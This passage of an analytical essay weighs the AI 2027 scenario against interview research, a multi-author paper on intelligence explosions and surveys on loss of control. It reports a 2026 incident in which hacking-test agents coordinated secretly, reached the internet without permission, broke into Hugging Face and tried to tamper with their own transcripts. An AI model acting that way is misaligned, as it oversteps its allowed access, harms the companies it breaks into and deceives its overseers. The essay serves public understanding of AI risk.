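People other than the few who write these scenarios share their premises. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might speed up AI research, whether companies would release the systems that did it, and what the risks were.

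Twenty of the 25 participants interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

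*AI 2027* also depends on a company keeping its best models to itself. According to Field and colleagues, 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly do this. When the answers are sorted more strictly, only ten of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, while four expected public release and six gave a mixed answer. Those who expected release mostly cited the need for revenue and investment.

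Researchers at the leading companies generally saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies may have better evidence, since they see new models first. But people who already believe research will be automated are also more likely to take jobs there, and the companies want to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

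The interviews give less support to a takeover. The most common worries were that automated research would make every other AI risk worse (18 interviews) and that society would be unable to keep up (17). Six participants raised the concentration of power. The main concerns do not include a separate category for AIs that hide their goals from their developers.

Twenty out of 25 is also a poor estimate of opinion among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 14 per cent agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They don't claim that their results show a consensus. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because the interviewer asked about *AI 2027*, and described it to anyone who didn't know it, before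 asking participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion.

Opinion has probably moved since then. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive the following year. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, described a survey in which dozens of current and former officials gave at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would lose control of AI. Nearly half the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. Officials have no special insight into whether models hide their goals, so the survey is better evidence that concern has spread to government than that it is justified.

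### The argument without a story

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes much of the same case without characters or plot. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They consider each possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion separately and describe how good the evidence is.

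They begin with how many researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and they estimate that a day of one researcher's work takes about 500,000. That gives

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Both the 15 million in *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's 100 million fall within this range. The enormous workforce is therefore a reasonable extrapolation, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models.

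The paper's speedup is slower than the one in *AI 2027*. Chan and colleagues use estimates of the return to research in three areas of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. These are above 1, the level at which progress can keep accelerating, but for two of the three areas the margin of error extends below 1. On the average figures, each doubling in the quality of AI software would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, as doublings do now, nine of them would take

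4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises tenfold in three months. The 17-month figure could be too long, because the calculation leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers, or too short, because it assumes that the lab never runs short of chips or data. Either way, someone can accept the general argument for an intelligence explosion and still reject the story's timetable.

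The evidence on the other obstacles is thinner. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no direct evidence on how much training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress, and no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. A story can easily hide such gaps by having a breakthrough arrive when it is needed, as when OpenBrain's AIs find a better training method in March 2027.

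The paper agrees with the scenarios that automation could weaken oversight and let misaligned systems corrupt the training of their successors. One example is a 2026 incident at OpenAI, which had set about 1,200 agents to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Since hacking was their assigned task, the incident is stronger evidence that containment can fail than that the agents had plans of their own.

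Chan and colleagues present loss of control as a possibility, without estimating how likely it is. This claim is much weaker than a forecast and easier to defend. Their paper is not entirely independent of *AI 2027*, because four of the paper's co-authors (Bengio, Anton Korinek, Samuel Hammond and Sören Mindermann) reviewed the scenario before it came out. But the paper cites the scenario only in a note on trends in the length of tasks AI can do, and none of the paper's calculations rely on the scenario.

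### Does the form persuade more than it proves?

One aim of *AI 2027* was to persuade readers. Alexander hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to argue about specifics. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish reading it.

A story can feel real without being likely. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) told Kokotajlo that reading the scenario had given him about two hours of "pretty dark thoughts", until his work and his children distracted him. A reader can have that reaction without checking any of the scenario's estimates.

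Brookings (2020), an American think tank, described a related problem called anchoring, in which people base all their later estimates on the first one they see, and which is more likely when they plan around a single scenario. Something like this happened with the date in the title of *AI 2027*. Lifland had not expected so many readers to concentrate on the timeline, and some focused on 2027 itself. He and his co-authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that one would make them look too confident. But the second ending doesn't help prevent readers from anchoring on the speed of research, because both endings follow the same intelligence explosion.

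Governments often use several scenarios for this reason. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, so five futures leave out most of them. Presenting several futures makes it harder to mistake any one for a prediction, but it also means that nobody can later say the forecast was wrong.

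*AI 2027* calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting a third world war, but points out that the American military still finds it useful to game out a war over Taiwan. Working through the whole picture made the AI Futures Project team notice questions they had missed, and making specific predictions let others judge them later. The team offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Critics found real faults in the timelines model, which the team later replaced, but Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good scenarios of their own.

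AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, because the attempt will often expose a weakness. For example, the team tried and failed to write a realistic ending with a long slowdown. But the result depends on what the writer finds plausible. Someone who already thinks alignment is very hard will have trouble believing any happy ending, and someone who likes a policy can assume away its main difficulty. The test would be more convincing if a policy's critics wrote the story in which it succeeds.

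This is a good defence of using scenarios to find mistakes. It gives much less reason to believe a scenario just because nobody has found a mistake in it, since many different scenarios can be free of obvious mistakes.

### Who has AI 2027 influenced?

More than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, according to the interview introduction *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox later reported millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. Congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in the team's tabletop exercises. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments hold war games about an intelligence explosion and cite the *AI 2027* exercise as an example.

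This is good evidence that influential people know the story, but not that any of them made a different decision because of it. It is also hard to predict which decision the story would encourage. An official who reads about China stealing an American model might conclude that the two countries need a treaty, or that the United States needs to move faster.

The AI companies probably learned little from the scenario. Kokotajlo told Douthat that their leaders had for years been discussing loss of control and the danger of one person using AI to become a dictator. He cited emails from court cases involving OpenAI, where the founders argued about who should control the company. Researchers at the leading labs have told him that the scenario seems less wild to them than it does to the public. That may be because they have better information, but it may also be because Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI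 and was partly writing down ideas that already circulated there.

*AI 2027* would be harder to grade as a forecast if it influenced events. If it persuaded a government to prevent an intelligence explosion, its prediction would fail partly because people had acted on it. GO-Science limits this problem by leaving British policy responses out of its scenarios, so that officials can use them to compare policies.
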